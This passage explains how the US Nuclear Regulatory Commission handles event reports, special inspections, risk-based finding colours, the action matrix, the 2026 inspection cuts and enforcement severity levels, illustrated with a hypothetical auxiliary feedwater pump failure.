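NRC staff use LERs to look for trends and precursors, monitor each plant's performance, and confirm that it still matches the assumptions behind its licence.

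Inspectors, often the residents, normally review each LER. They compare it with plant records, consider whether the stated cause and corrective actions are convincing, and check whether the licensee broke any requirements. They then close the LER in an inspection report, which also records any finding or violation. Failing to file an LER, or filing a false one, can itself lead to a penalty.

Anyone can read LERs in the NRC's online library. If an LER describes a pump failure, a company with the same type of pump can check its own plant without waiting for a warning. Journalists and local residents can compare the reporting company's account with the inspectors'.

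### The gravest events: reports to Congress

The NRC must tell Congress each year about abnormal occurrences, which a 1974 law defines as unscheduled events that the agency considers significant for public health or safety. The requirement includes events at hospitals and industrial users of radioactive material as well as power plants. For each event, the agency describes the probable consequences, the causes and the steps taken to prevent a repeat.

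The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal year 2025, published in June 2026, describes nine events, none of them at a commercial nuclear power plant. Four were medical events. In one of the others, an industrial radiography camera containing a strong radioactive source disappeared overnight from a worker's vehicle outside a hotel in North Carolina.

A regulator can receive a report without recognising its importance. In July 2023, for example, a hospital in Kansas City, Missouri, told the NRC that a patient had been pregnant when she received radioactive iodine for thyroid cancer. The fetus had received about 33 rem, more than six times the threshold for an abnormal occurrence. NRC staff inspected the hospital the following month but did not identify the case as a potential abnormal occurrence until July 2025. They now regularly review the events database for such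 cases.

The annual report is also slow. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that all five commissioners had voted to approve it by March 27, 2026, almost six months after the fiscal year ended. The agency separately promises to inform Congress promptly of any significant event. The report may not be directly comparable with those from earlier years, because the NRC revised its criteria in August 2025 and used the new version for the whole fiscal year.

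### Example: the written reports after the 02:00 trip

In the hypothetical event, the reactor tripped on Monday and auxiliary feedwater pump A failed shortly after starting. On Wednesday engineers discovered that the pump had contained the wrong part for 40 days. The written rule applies as follows:

| What happened | Trigger in 50.73 | LER? | 60 days start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor trips | Start of a listed safety system | Yes | Monday |
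| Auxiliary feedwater starts | Start of a listed safety system | Yes | Monday |
| The plant ran for 40 days without a working pump A | Condition prohibited by the technical specifications | Yes | Wednesday |
| Pump A could not remove heat | Safety function | No, because pump B was available | None |
| Workers fitted the wrong part in pump A | Common cause | No, because it affected only one train | None |

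The licensee could defend Wednesday as the discovery date for the 40-day condition, because Monday's failure alone gave no firm evidence that the pump had been broken for more than a few minutes. But if a mechanic had noticed the wrong part on Tuesday and engineers had only confirmed it on Wednesday, the 60 days would start on Tuesday. A cautious licensee would count the 60 days from Monday to avoid a dispute over the discovery date.

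The NRC allows one LER to cover several events if they are related and happen close together during a single activity. The loss of main feedwater and the wrong part have different causes, so two LERs are probably the safer choice. The LER about the trip would still have to mention pump A's failure, because the pump failed during the event.

Other triggers would apply if the facts were slightly different. If workers had taken pump B apart for six hours during the 40 days, the plant would have had no working auxiliary feedwater pump for those six hours. The licensee would have to report the lost safety function in writing, but would not have to call on Wednesday under this trigger because pump B was working again. If workers had also fitted the same wrong part in another safety system and disabled one of its trains, the common-cause clause would apply even though both systems still had a working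 train.

In the LER about pump A, the licensee would have to explain how workers fitted the wrong part. Perhaps two similar parts shared a shelf and the procedure did not require anyone to check the part number. The licensee would also have to disclose that staff discovered the failure when the plant needed the pump, so an inspector would probably ask why the post-maintenance test had missed it. In the safety assessment, the licensee could point out that pump B was available throughout. It would also have to give the pump's maker and model, which other plants could use to check whether they had made the same mistake.

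## When does a report bring a special inspection?

A special inspection is an unscheduled visit to look into one event. The NRC may carry one out if the event raises certain safety concerns and had an estimated chance of at least one in a million of leading to core damage. For more serious events, the NRC can send an augmented inspection team or an incident investigation team. It can also send inspectors for a few kinds of event without estimating the risk.

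Management Directive 8.3, *NRC Incident Investigation Program* (NRC, 2023), sets out the procedure. The NRC last revised it in May 2023. A 2001 revision broadened the risk criteria for the two larger teams and added a reference to special inspections. A chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), gives staff more detailed instructions. The NRC revised that chapter in May 2025, so some details in the 2023 text may have changed.

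### Screening the event

After a notification arrives, the NRC regional office responsible for the plant gathers the facts with the help of its inspectors. A headquarters branch that studies operating experience helps fill in the details and considers whether other plants could have the same problem. The directive also covers serious degraded conditions that the licensee or the NRC discovers later, so the process can start without a phone call.

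Regional staff then check the event against a list of deterministic criteria, which are yes-or-no questions that need no calculation of probability. For a power reactor, they ask whether the event involved:

- operation outside the conditions that the plant's design allows for;
- a major deficiency in design, construction or operation that could affect safety at other plants;
- a significant loss of integrity in the fuel, the reactor's cooling system or the containment building;
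- the loss of a safety function, or several failures in the systems that were responding to the event;
- other possible harmful implications for similar plants;
- a significant and unexpected interaction between systems;
- repeated failures of safety equipment, or deficiencies in operations;
- questions or concerns about the licensee's performance;
- circumstances that are unusually complex, unique or poorly understood, or that raise security concerns.

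The directive adds separate criteria for security, such as an intrusion into the plant's protected area.

Several criteria are broad. For example, almost any mistake by plant staff could raise a "question or concern" about performance. But one "yes" normally leads only to a risk estimate, so a false alarm takes an NRC analyst a few hours. Wrongly answering "no" to every question is more serious, because then nobody may estimate the risk.

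The manual chapter also lists events that generally do not need this evaluation, unless something else made them worse. Among them are:

- an uncomplicated scram;
- an isolated failure in a routine equipment test;
- an instrument that a periodic test finds out of calibration;
- a brief loss of cooling in a reactor that is already shut down, if operators restore it before using up 20 percent of the time before the water would boil.

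Many of the scrams that licensees must report by phone within four hours therefore don't lead to a special inspection. Staff also don't have to evaluate equipment that is out of service only for planned maintenance, as long as the licensee manages the work under the applicable rules.

### Estimating how close the plant came to core damage

If an event meets at least one criterion, a senior risk analyst in the regional office estimates its conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event, given the failures that occurred, would have ended in core damage.

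Unlike core damage frequency, this estimate leaves out how often an accident is likely to begin, because the event has already happened. The analyst takes a computer model of the plant and makes three changes:

1. Set the probability of the initiating event, such as a loss of main feedwater, to 1.
2. Set equipment that failed, or was out for maintenance or testing, to failed.
3. Leave the remaining equipment and operator actions at their usual chances of failure, even if they worked on the day.

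The model then gives the chance that the remaining defences would also fail. The last of the three changes matters because almost every event ends safely. If the analyst treated each success as certain, the result would almost always be zero.

In the hypothetical event, the reactor tripped after losing main feedwater, and auxiliary feedwater pump A failed. Core damage would then have required three more failures. Pump B would have had to stop, staff would have had to fail to restore main feedwater in time, and emergency cooling would have had to fail too. For that last defence, operators open relief valves on the reactor's cooling system and pump in cold water to carry the heat away. With invented probabilities for these failures, the calculation is:

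| Defence | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| Auxiliary feedwater pump B | 0.003 |
| Staff restoring main feedwater | 0.1 |
| Emergency cooling through the relief valves | 0.01 |

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000003, or three in a million.

A real model would add up many such sequences, including ones that begin when a relief valve sticks open.

The same method gives the effect of pump A's failure on the risk. Suppose pump A had been available, and that 5 percent of either pump's failures have a cause that stops both. The chance of losing both pumps would be about 0.00016, and the chance of core damage about 0.16 in a million. Pump A's failure therefore made core damage roughly 19 times as likely as it would have been after the same trip with both pumps available.

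The estimate can also change a lot in the first few days. On Monday nobody knows why pump A failed. If the analyst allows a 5 percent chance that the same cause will stop pump B, pump B's chance of failure rises from 0.003 to about 0.053, and the conditional core damage probability rises to 53 in a million. On Wednesday engineers find the wrong part in pump A and the correct one in pump B. The analyst can then rule out that shared cause and return the estimate to three in a million.

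The directive tells staff to identify the sequences that contribute most to the risk estimate, consider how confident they are in the failure rates, and test how much the doubtful rates affect the result. If the risk is too hard to quantify, staff rely on the deterministic criteria and what they know about the event.

For a fault that did not cause or accompany an event, such as a broken pump that staff find during a test, the calculation must also include the chance that an accident would have started while the fault lasted. The NRC acknowledges that the result is a fundamentally different quantity but lets managers compare both kinds of estimate with the same thresholds.

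The NRC also uses its reviews of accident precursors to refine how its plant models treat factors such as common-cause failures and operator recovery.

### Choosing the level of response

The estimate gives managers a range of options. Most of the bands offer a choice between two responses:

| Conditional core damage probability | Options | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No additional inspection | Regional office |
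| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | No additional inspection, or a special inspection | Regional administrator |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Special inspection or augmented inspection team | Regional administrator, after consulting two office directors at headquarters |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Augmented inspection team or incident investigation team | Executive director for operations, after consulting the regional administrator |
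| Above 1 in 1,000 | Incident investigation team | Executive director for operations |

The regional administrator heads one of the NRC's regional offices, and the executive director for operations is the agency's most senior staff official. If the estimated risk is one in 100,000 or higher, the region must promptly contact headquarters, where a second group of analysts evaluates it. The two groups try to agree, and they should explain to the managers any difference that could affect the decision.

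The bands overlap because an estimate made within days of an event is uncertain. In an overlap, managers weigh that uncertainty together with the deterministic criteria. An event with an unexplained cause might get a greater response than a well-understood event with the same estimate. This is sensible, but it means an outsider cannot tell from the estimate alone whether the NRC should have sent a team.

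If an event affected the containment building, analysts also estimate the probability of a large, early release of radioactive material, where practical. The thresholds for that probability are ten times lower, so a special inspection becomes an option at one in ten million.

Some events can justify a team without any calculation. Under the manual chapter, staff should consider an incident investigation team if the plant reached a site area emergency, exceeded a safety limit in its technical specifications, or had an intruder in its protected area. They should consider at least an augmented inspection team after confirmed tampering with important safety equipment. They should consider a special inspection if, for example, the licensee seriously mishandled an actual emergency, cannot find an irradiated fuel rod, or has lost a weapon.

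One of these criteria refers directly to the telephone rule. Staff should consider a special inspection if a licensee has phoned in an event related to health, safety or the environment that is likely to cause significant public or government concern. The NRC can therefore inspect an event that alarmed people even if it posed little danger to the reactor.

### Recording the decision

Regional staff record their answers and the risk estimate on a form, which a branch chief and a division director review. The staff should generally file the form within seven days of the event or the discovery of the fault. They must also explain any decision not to inspect. To document that decision fully, they need to complete the forms for both the risk-based and the purely deterministic criteria.

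The NRC added the seven-day limit in December 2023, when it replaced the chapter's 2011 version. It also accepted its inspector general's audit recommendations to publish the decisions that contain no sensitive information, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 23-036* (2023). These decisions appear in the agency's online library as "MD 8.3 Reactive Inspection Evaluation", normally when the NRC publishes the related inspection report.

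Publishing the forms makes the screening easier to check. Outsiders can look for events that managers considered but declined to inspect, which a count of special inspections would leave out, and compare the reasons given by different regions. Events that staff never evaluated would still be missing from the forms.

### The three teams

The teams differ mainly in their independence from the people who normally oversee the plant:

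| | Special inspection | Augmented inspection team | Incident investigation team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One or more technical experts, mainly from the region | Technical experts from the region, often with others from headquarters, contractors or other regions | Technical experts led by an NRC senior manager |
| Previous work on the plant | Allowed | Allowed | Avoided as far as possible |
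| Reports to | Regional administrator | Regional administrator | Executive director for operations |
| Final report | No deadline in the directive | No deadline in the directive | 45 days after activation, unless the executive director allows longer |

All three start as soon as practicable after the plant is safe and stable. For a special inspection or an augmented team, the regional administrator normally issues a charter, a memorandum to the team leader that lists what to examine. It may cover the sequence of events, the performance of equipment and operators, earlier warning signs and the licensee's immediate repairs. Managers can change the charter if the inspectors find something important.

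An incident investigation team must also consider whether the NRC's own actions before and during the event were timely and adequate, so its members should be people who have not licensed or inspected the plant. The NRC's inspector general, who audits the agency independently, takes part as an observer. The team briefs the commissioners about a week after delivering its report, and the NRC publishes the report. The commissioners must then approve the follow-up actions that the executive director assigns.

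For some accidents, the executive director can recommend that the commissioners set up an independent accident review group, either in addition to an incident investigation team or in place of one. The 2023 revision of the directive clarified when to do so.

### Gathering facts rather than imposing penalties

In a special inspection, inspectors establish what happened and why, assess how serious it was, and tell their managers about any safety concern that needs attention. The inspection is not a sanction, and the inspectors cannot fine the licensee or change its licence. If they find that the licensee broke a requirement, the NRC deals with the violation through its normal enforcement process, which uses a separate method to grade the finding.

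Under the directive, special inspectors and augmented teams at power reactors also should not assess longer-term corrective actions, such as a new training programme. The NRC reasons that this could delay fact-finding and place an unwarranted burden on the licensee. Other inspectors check those actions later. Special inspectors refer any suspected deliberate wrongdoing to a separate process for handling allegations.

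Incident investigation teams are even further removed from enforcement. They do not specifically assess whether the licensee violated NRC rules, and they do not decide when the plant may restart. This probably makes it easier to interview plant staff about their mistakes, but it cannot remove their fear of penalties, because the NRC can still use the facts they gather in an enforcement case.

If there are significant safety concerns while an investigation continues, the regional administrator issues a confirmatory action letter, which records the licensee's commitments to the NRC. The licensee might agree to leave failed equipment untouched, preserve data or keep the reactor shut down until the NRC concurs with a restart. If the event brought an incident investigation team, the executive director must also concur with the restart.

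A special inspection can affect plants other than the one that reported the event. On January 30, 2012, an insulator broke in the switchyard of the Byron plant in Illinois, and unit 2 lost one of the three phases of its grid supply. The reactor tripped, but the plant's electrical protection did not detect the fault and left safety equipment connected to the faulty supply. Operators diagnosed the problem and disconnected the supply about eight minutes later. The NRC sent a special inspection, and that July it asked the licensees of all operating power reactors whether their plants had the same weakness. More than 14 years after the event, the NRC was still revising its instructions for inspecting the industry's remedy. The inspection manual's table of contents lists a fourth revision dated August 28, 2026 (NRC, 2026).

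### The effect of the 2026 reforms

The 2026 oversight reforms do not appear to have changed this procedure. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, a law firm's summary of the commissioners' decisions, describes changes to routine inspections, security exercises and the screening of minor findings, but none to Management Directive 8.3. The manual's table of contents shows that, as of August 28, 2026, the NRC had last revised the chapter on choosing a response in May 2025 and the procedures for special inspections and augmented teams in June 2022.

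The reforms could still affect the procedure indirectly. Regional staff rely partly on inspectors' observations to answer the questions about repeated failures and licensee performance, and cuts in routine inspection will leave them with fewer observations. But the cuts will also free some of the resident inspectors' time, and Morgan Lewis reports that they will be available for other oversight work.

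Future changes may also attract less attention. The commissioners have decided that staff can generally revise the Reactor Oversight Process without a Commission vote. Staff can instead inform the commissioners afterwards or in advance through a paper or note, and some of those notes are not public.

### Example: the decision after the 02:00 trip

An uncomplicated scram would not normally need an evaluation, but in the hypothetical event, a backup pump also failed. The wrong part raises a question about the licensee's performance, because maintenance workers installed it and the post-maintenance test did not detect the mistake. The problem might also affect other plants that stock similar parts. Regional staff therefore ask for a risk estimate.

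At three in a million, the event falls in the band between one in a million and one in 100,000, so the regional administrator can choose no additional inspection or a special inspection without consulting headquarters. If the region had decided on Monday, using the estimate of 53 in a million, it would have chosen between a special inspection and an augmented team.

Suppose the regional administrator sends two inspectors for a special inspection the following week. The licensee ran the plant for 40 days without knowing that pump A was broken, and the same maintenance weakness could affect other equipment. There is also a reasonable case for sending nobody, since pump B worked, engineers have found the cause, and the resident inspectors can review the LERs once they are submitted.

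Under their charter, the inspectors are to reconstruct the trip and find out how the wrong part reached the pump, why the test did not reveal it, and whether workers fitted the same part elsewhere in the plant. They compare the storeroom's records with the work order and interview the mechanics. They learn that the test ran the pump for only a few minutes at low flow, too briefly for the part to fail.

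The inspectors record that the plant exceeded the 72-hour limit in its technical specifications and that the licensee's test was inadequate. They do not decide on a penalty. Regional managers must now determine how serious the licensee's failures were, which is a different question from how dangerous the trip was.

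## How is the seriousness of what inspectors find measured?

The NRC grades most findings by how much the licensee's failure increased the risk of core damage. The grades run from green, the least serious, through white and yellow to red. They are part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which the agency introduced in 2000 after concerns that its previous grading system was inconsistent and subjective. A plant's grades help determine how closely the NRC inspects it. Some violations, such as failing to report an event, do not suit this scale, so the NRC grades them by severity level instead.

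### From a problem to a finding

Inspectors first decide whether a problem involves a performance deficiency. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), this means the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The standard can be one the licensee set for itself.

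The deficiency is the licensee's failure, not the broken equipment. If a pump stops because the maintenance procedure was inadequate, the deficiency is the procedure. If it stops because of a flaw that nobody could reasonably have detected, there is no deficiency and the NRC assigns no colour, however dangerous the breakdown was. The agency can still respond in other ways, such as changing its rules.

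Inspectors then decide whether the deficiency is "more than minor". Only a deficiency that passes this test becomes a finding. The licensee must correct minor violations too, and the NRC can escalate any that the licensee leaves uncorrected or commits wilfully.

Since May 18, 2026, the test has depended mainly on whether the deficiency had an actual effect:

- A mistake that caused an unplanned scram is more than minor. A mistake that might have made the plant less stable in future is generally minor.
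- A mistake that put safety equipment out of service is more than minor. If the equipment lost some of its safety margin but could still do its job, the mistake is generally minor.
- If the equipment could do its job only because of repairs, temporary measures or a new analysis, the result is a green finding.

Inspectors can also drop an issue if the licence is ambiguous, the question would take a lot of work to resolve, and the issue would have very low significance even if they were right. Staff who want to depart from the screening result must take the case to a review board and get approval from a director at headquarters.

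### The four colours

The NRC assigns colours through its significance determination process, which sorts findings into seven areas, called cornerstones, such as emergency preparedness and the systems that mitigate accidents. An inspector answers a set of questions for the relevant area to determine whether the finding is green or needs further evaluation. Few findings rise above green. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how well licensees find and fix their own problems, and 12 of them were white.

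For a finding that needs a detailed risk evaluation, an analyst estimates how much the deficiency raised the plant's core damage frequency above its normal level. The current manual chapter, the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), sets these thresholds:

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low significance. Performance is acceptable. |
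| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low significance. Performance is acceptable, but the risk is outside the normal range. |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate significance. Performance is still acceptable, but the safety margin is significantly smaller. |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High significance. The plant may have lost an unacceptable amount of its safety margin. |

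The thresholds for a large, early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. Some areas, such as security, have criteria that do not depend on core damage frequency.

The NRC (2011) used the same limits for yellow and red findings as it does now, but its descriptions were harsher. It called a yellow finding "substantial" rather than "moderate", and it said without qualification that a red finding was associated with an unacceptable loss of safety margin.

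### Example: the colour of the pump finding

In the hypothetical event, the licensee could have kept the wrong part out of auxiliary feedwater pump A by checking the part number, or found it by running a longer test, so there was a performance deficiency. The deficiency was more than minor because the pump could not work.

Suppose the plant's core damage frequency is normally 1.0 in 100,000 per year, and 4.65 in 100,000 with pump A disabled. The pump was disabled for 40 days before the trip, so the increase is

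(0.0000465 − 0.00001) × 40 ÷ 365 = 0.000004,

or four in a million. The finding is white.

With these figures, each day without the pump adds one in ten million to the result. The finding would have been green if staff had found the part within ten days, and it would have become yellow after 100 days. The NRC also counts repair time when the equipment could not work, so three days of repair would raise the result to 4.3 in a million, which is still white.

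The result is close to the trip's conditional core damage probability of three in a million, but only by coincidence. That probability measures the danger of the trip. The finding's colour is based on the risk the licensee's mistake added across every accident that could have started during the 40 days, each weighted by its usual frequency.

The finding would still have been white if the reactor had never tripped and a mechanic had found the wrong part on day 40. But an unforeseeable failure of pump A during the trip would not have led to a finding, even though the trip would have been just as dangerous.

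### How a licensee can contest a colour

A panel of NRC officials reviews any finding that may be white or worse and chooses a preliminary colour. The licensee can accept it, respond in writing or argue its case at a regulatory conference, which is normally public. The panel then reconsiders, and the NRC aims to issue a final decision within 255 days of identifying the problem.

In 2026 the NRC added an optional "choice call" before the preliminary decision. A licensee with nothing to add can use the call to go straight to a final decision, according to Morgan Lewis.

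Licensees can often dispute the assumptions behind the number. To turn the pump finding green, this licensee would have to cut the estimated increase by three quarters. It might argue that operators could have supplied water in another way, which would lower the figure of 4.65 in 100,000. It might also dispute when the fault began. If the evidence showed that pump A could have worked until nine days before the trip, the increase would be 0.9 in a million.

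The licensee can appeal against the final colour on limited grounds. The finding still counts against the plant during the appeal, so appealing does not by itself postpone closer inspection.

### The action matrix

The action matrix is a table that converts a plant's record into a level of oversight. Its inputs are findings and performance indicators, which are statistics that licensees send to the NRC every quarter, such as the number of unplanned scrams. The indicators have the same four colours. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) describes five main columns:

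| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green inputs, or white findings that the licensee identified itself | The routine baseline inspections |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or more other white inputs | An extra inspection of the licensee's analysis of the causes |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow input | A broader inspection, in which the NRC independently checks how far the problem extends, and a meeting with the regional administrator |
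| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Several yellow inputs or one red | A wide inspection that includes safety culture, an outside assessment of that culture, written commitments and a meeting with the commissioners |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public | An order to shut the plant down |

The NRC assigns plants to the first four columns almost mechanically from the colours, but placing a plant in the fifth requires a judgement about the licensee. Grounds for doing so include repeated serious violations and a pattern of failing to fix significant problems. The NRC normally expects a plant to be in column 4 before it moves to column 5, but does not require this.

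A plant leaves a higher column only after it satisfies the extra inspection, even if its indicators have returned to green. To leave column 4, it must also meet its written commitments. In rare cases, the executive director for operations can approve a stronger or weaker response than the matrix prescribes, and the NRC publishes the reasons.

Most plants need little of this process. The NRC put five of the country's 95 operating reactors in column 2 for 2025, including both at Watts Bar in Tennessee (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category For 2025*).

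The NRC's commissioners relaxed the matrix in January 2026 through a decision memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (2026). White findings that a licensee identifies itself no longer count towards its column, although inspectors still follow them up. Several white inputs are also no longer enough to put a plant in column 3. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) added the new entry criteria to the inspection manual on May 14.

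The first change is meant to encourage licensees to look for their own problems. The hypothetical plant would not benefit and would move to column 2, because pump A's fault was discovered when the pump failed, and the manual does not treat a fault discovered that way as licensee-identified. If staff had found the wrong part during a voluntary check of the storeroom, the plant could have stayed in column 1 with the same white finding.

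The second change is harder to justify on safety grounds. Morgan Lewis reports that it is supposed to match the response more closely to the significance of white findings. But several white findings at one plant may share a cause, such as poor maintenance, that is more serious than any one of the findings. The NRC still expects the licensee to analyse white inputs in the same cornerstone together, but the broader inspection is no longer automatic.

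### The 2026 inspection cuts

The commissioners' vote in March 2026 to cut routine inspection also approved the new screening criteria for findings. Their decision is officially SRM-SECY-26-0014, another memorandum in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) series. The staff's proposal, the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), estimated the annual inspection hours at a typical site:

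| Area | Previous hours | Proposed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The overall cut is 38 percent, or about 37 percent without security, which the commissioners decided on separately. Reactor safety inspections alone fall by 30 percent.

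The commissioners cut engineering inspections, which look for hidden design flaws, more than the staff had proposed. The staff wanted to reduce them from an average of 280 hours a year to 175. The commissioners approved the 175-hour inspection but scheduled it only once every three years, or about 58 hours a year. This change alone would increase the total cut to about 44 percent. But the commissioners also kept a team inspection of licensees' corrective action programmes that the staff had wanted to abolish, although it will be smaller and less frequent.

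The NRC's main argument is that plants have improved much faster than inspection has shrunk. Between 2000 and the start of the reforms, baseline hours fell by only about 7 percent. Over roughly the same period:

- the annual number of accident precursors fell by about 60 percent;
- scrams fell by about half, despite a slight recent rise;
- findings above green averaged about 70 percent fewer a year from 2015 than in 2000–2014.

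The agency was also under political pressure to make cuts. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed it to make oversight more efficient, and Executive Order 14300 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens.

These trends are good evidence that plants became safer, but weaker evidence that they will stay as safe with less inspection, because inspection may have contributed to the improvement. The staff acknowledged that they could not work out from the trends how many inspection hours are needed, and that changes to the security thresholds accounted for part of the fall in findings above green.

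The NRC's new screening criteria are intended to make findings more consistent across its regional offices. The offices had recorded very different numbers of green findings, and the problem came up repeatedly in surveys and evaluations between 2015 and 2023. Asking whether equipment stopped working leaves less room for disagreement than asking whether a weakness might matter later. The change also means the NRC will record fewer early signs of trouble.

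The staff raised some of the clearest objections in their own proposal. They warned that inspectors might miss hidden problems without large team inspections and might take longer to notice early signs of declining performance. They also warned that fewer documented findings could reduce public confidence. The official who reviewed the proposal for the NRC's Midwestern region did not agree to it, and the staff recorded a formal objection to the screening criteria. The NRC has not published the text of that objection.

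In a written vote published by the NRC, one commissioner supported reorganising the resident inspectors' work but warned that "the devil will be in the details". The commissioner cited Stephen Burns, a former chair, who had also urged care.

The agency may also lack enough experienced people to do the remaining work. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC was losing its most senior staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Resident inspectors are supposed to take over some work from regional specialists, but seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025, according to the NRC, though this was an improvement on previous years.

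### Less inspection and more reliance on self-reports

The cuts matter most for hidden faults, which resident inspectors are unlikely to notice and nobody can report until someone looks for them.

If a design error was introduced at a random time, for example, the next engineering inspection used to come about six months later on average. It will now come about 18 months later, and the inspectors may not choose the faulty system for their sample. Morgan Lewis reports that Chairman Ho Nieh argued that inspectors can sample engineering work during other routine inspections when necessary. They should find some errors sooner that way, but mainly those they have a reason to suspect.

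The NRC is also checking less of the data that licensees supply. It is ending its separate procedure for verifying performance indicators and moving the important parts into other inspections. The staff's case is reasonable, because the procedure had found very few errors that changed a plant's column. But there may have been so few partly because licensees knew someone would check.

The reforms both strengthen and weaken licensees' incentive to look for problems. A licensee that finds a white problem itself now avoids column 2, so it has more reason to look. But inspectors are less likely to find a problem that the licensee has overlooked, so it also risks less by not looking. The first effect probably matters more at well-run plants, and the second at plants that are short of money or already neglecting maintenance, which are the ones the NRC most needs to find.

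The NRC may also find it harder to recognise a pattern of small mistakes. It looks for themes across findings, and the current manual requires at least 20 findings related to human performance, or 12 related to identifying and fixing problems, within an assessment period. With fewer green findings, plants will reach those thresholds less often. The commissioners have asked the staff to reconsider them.

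One objective of the inspection programme is to determine the causes of declining performance before it creates undue risk, according to the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026). The staff plan to assess by December 2028 whether the reforms have worked, and the commissioners have said that the NRC can increase inspection again if safety declines significantly.

A fall in the number of findings would be poor evidence that plants had become safer. Green findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. Less inspection or a higher threshold for recording a finding will reduce the count even if plants get no safer. Scrams and accident precursors depend less on how hard inspectors look, but they are too infrequent at any one plant to give much early warning.

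## What are the severity levels, and what if a plant fails to report?

Severity levels run from I, the most serious, to IV. The NRC uses them for violations that it cannot judge by colour alone, including failures to report. A forgotten LER is usually a level IV violation with no fine. If managers deliberately hid a fault that would have led the NRC to shut the reactor down, the violation would be level I. The company could then face a fine, and the people responsible could face an industry ban or criminal prosecution.

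The NRC explains how it chooses sanctions in its Enforcement Policy. The policy is not a regulation, so the commissioners can depart from it. The latest revision took effect on February 27, 2026. The NRC (2026) describes the changes as lessons learned, clarifications and additions, and the violation examples it lists as revised are in other areas, such as exports and fuel facilities. The examples and penalty steps below come from the previous version (NRC, 2025).

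### Why there are two tracks

The NRC handles most violations at operating reactors according to the colour of the related finding. It does not give them a severity level and does not normally fine the licensee. The main consequence is closer inspection under the action matrix.

A colour shows how much the licensee's failure raised the risk of an accident. This works for a broken pump but not for a missing report. Failing to report the pump doesn't change its condition, but the NRC can't respond to a problem it doesn't know about. A colour also ignores intent, since the wrong part adds the same risk whether a mechanic fitted it knowingly or by mistake.

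The NRC therefore assigns a severity level, under what it calls traditional enforcement, to a reactor violation that:

- had actual consequences, such as core damage, a radiation dose above the legal limit or the loss of a major safety barrier;
- may have impeded the NRC's oversight, such as a missing report or a change made without the required approval;
- was wilful, meaning that someone broke a requirement deliberately or with careless disregard for it;
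- has no connection with a finding.

One event can follow both tracks. If a mechanic deliberately skips a required check and a pump fails as a result, the NRC can assign a colour to the finding and a severity level to the wilful act. A draft of the 2026 revision, marked up in Crowell (2025), *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, lets the NRC consider the risk analysis when setting the severity level. But the severity level and any fine should not influence the colour, so the pump failure is not rated as more dangerous because the act was wilful.

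### The four levels

The policy gives examples for each level, which guide NRC staff but do not bind them:

| Level | Actual or potential consequences | Example from reactor operations |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | A system needed to control an accident fails when the plant calls on it |
| II | Significant | Such a system would have failed if the plant had called on it |
| III | Moderate | The licensee does not shut the reactor down when its technical specifications require it |
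| IV | Little or none, but more than a minor concern | Staff misapply the conventions for using the technical specifications |

In the first two examples, the system must have lost its whole safety function. Losing one train is not enough if the other still works.

For a missing or false report, the level depends mainly on what the NRC would have done with the right information and whether the failure was wilful. The policy's examples fit this pattern:

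| What the NRC would probably have done | Honest mistake | Careless disregard or deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered a shutdown or other immediate action | II | I |
| Reconsidered a regulatory position or made a substantial further inquiry | III | II |
| Made a smaller response, such as widening the next routine inspection | IV | Typically III or higher |

Failing to make a report required by 10 CFR 50.72 or 50.73 is one of the examples of a level IV violation. It rises to level III if the report concerned a level III violation. The NRC can assign a lower level to a late report than to a missing one.

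The same approach applies to performance indicators. A licensee that submits wrong data commits a level IV violation if the correct data would have turned an indicator from green to white, and a level III violation if they would have turned it yellow or red. These penalties matter more now that the NRC is ending its separate procedure for verifying the indicators.

The NRC normally cites a licensee for failing to report facts it knew, even if it did not realise they were reportable. It does not normally cite a licensee for failing to report something it did not know about. This is fair to a licensee with a hidden fault, but it also means a licensee cannot break the reporting rule by failing to look for faults, so the NRC has to deal with poor testing or maintenance through findings instead.

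### From a non-cited violation to a fine

The NRC generally takes no enforcement action over a minor violation. For anything more serious, the usual sanctions are:

1. **Non-cited violation.** The NRC records the violation in an inspection report and does not require a reply. This is the normal result for level IV violations and those linked to green findings, if the licensee has an adequate corrective action programme and uses it to fix the problem. Repeated violations can lose this treatment under traditional enforcement if the NRC finds them.
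2. **Notice of violation.** The licensee must normally explain the cause in writing, describe what it has done and will do, and give a date for full compliance. For levels I to III and for white, yellow or red findings, the NRC may require the answer under oath.
3. **Civil penalty.** The NRC considers a fine for every violation at levels I to III. It considers one for a violation linked to a coloured finding only if there were actual consequences.

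The NRC can also issue an order against the licence, either with a fine or in place of one.

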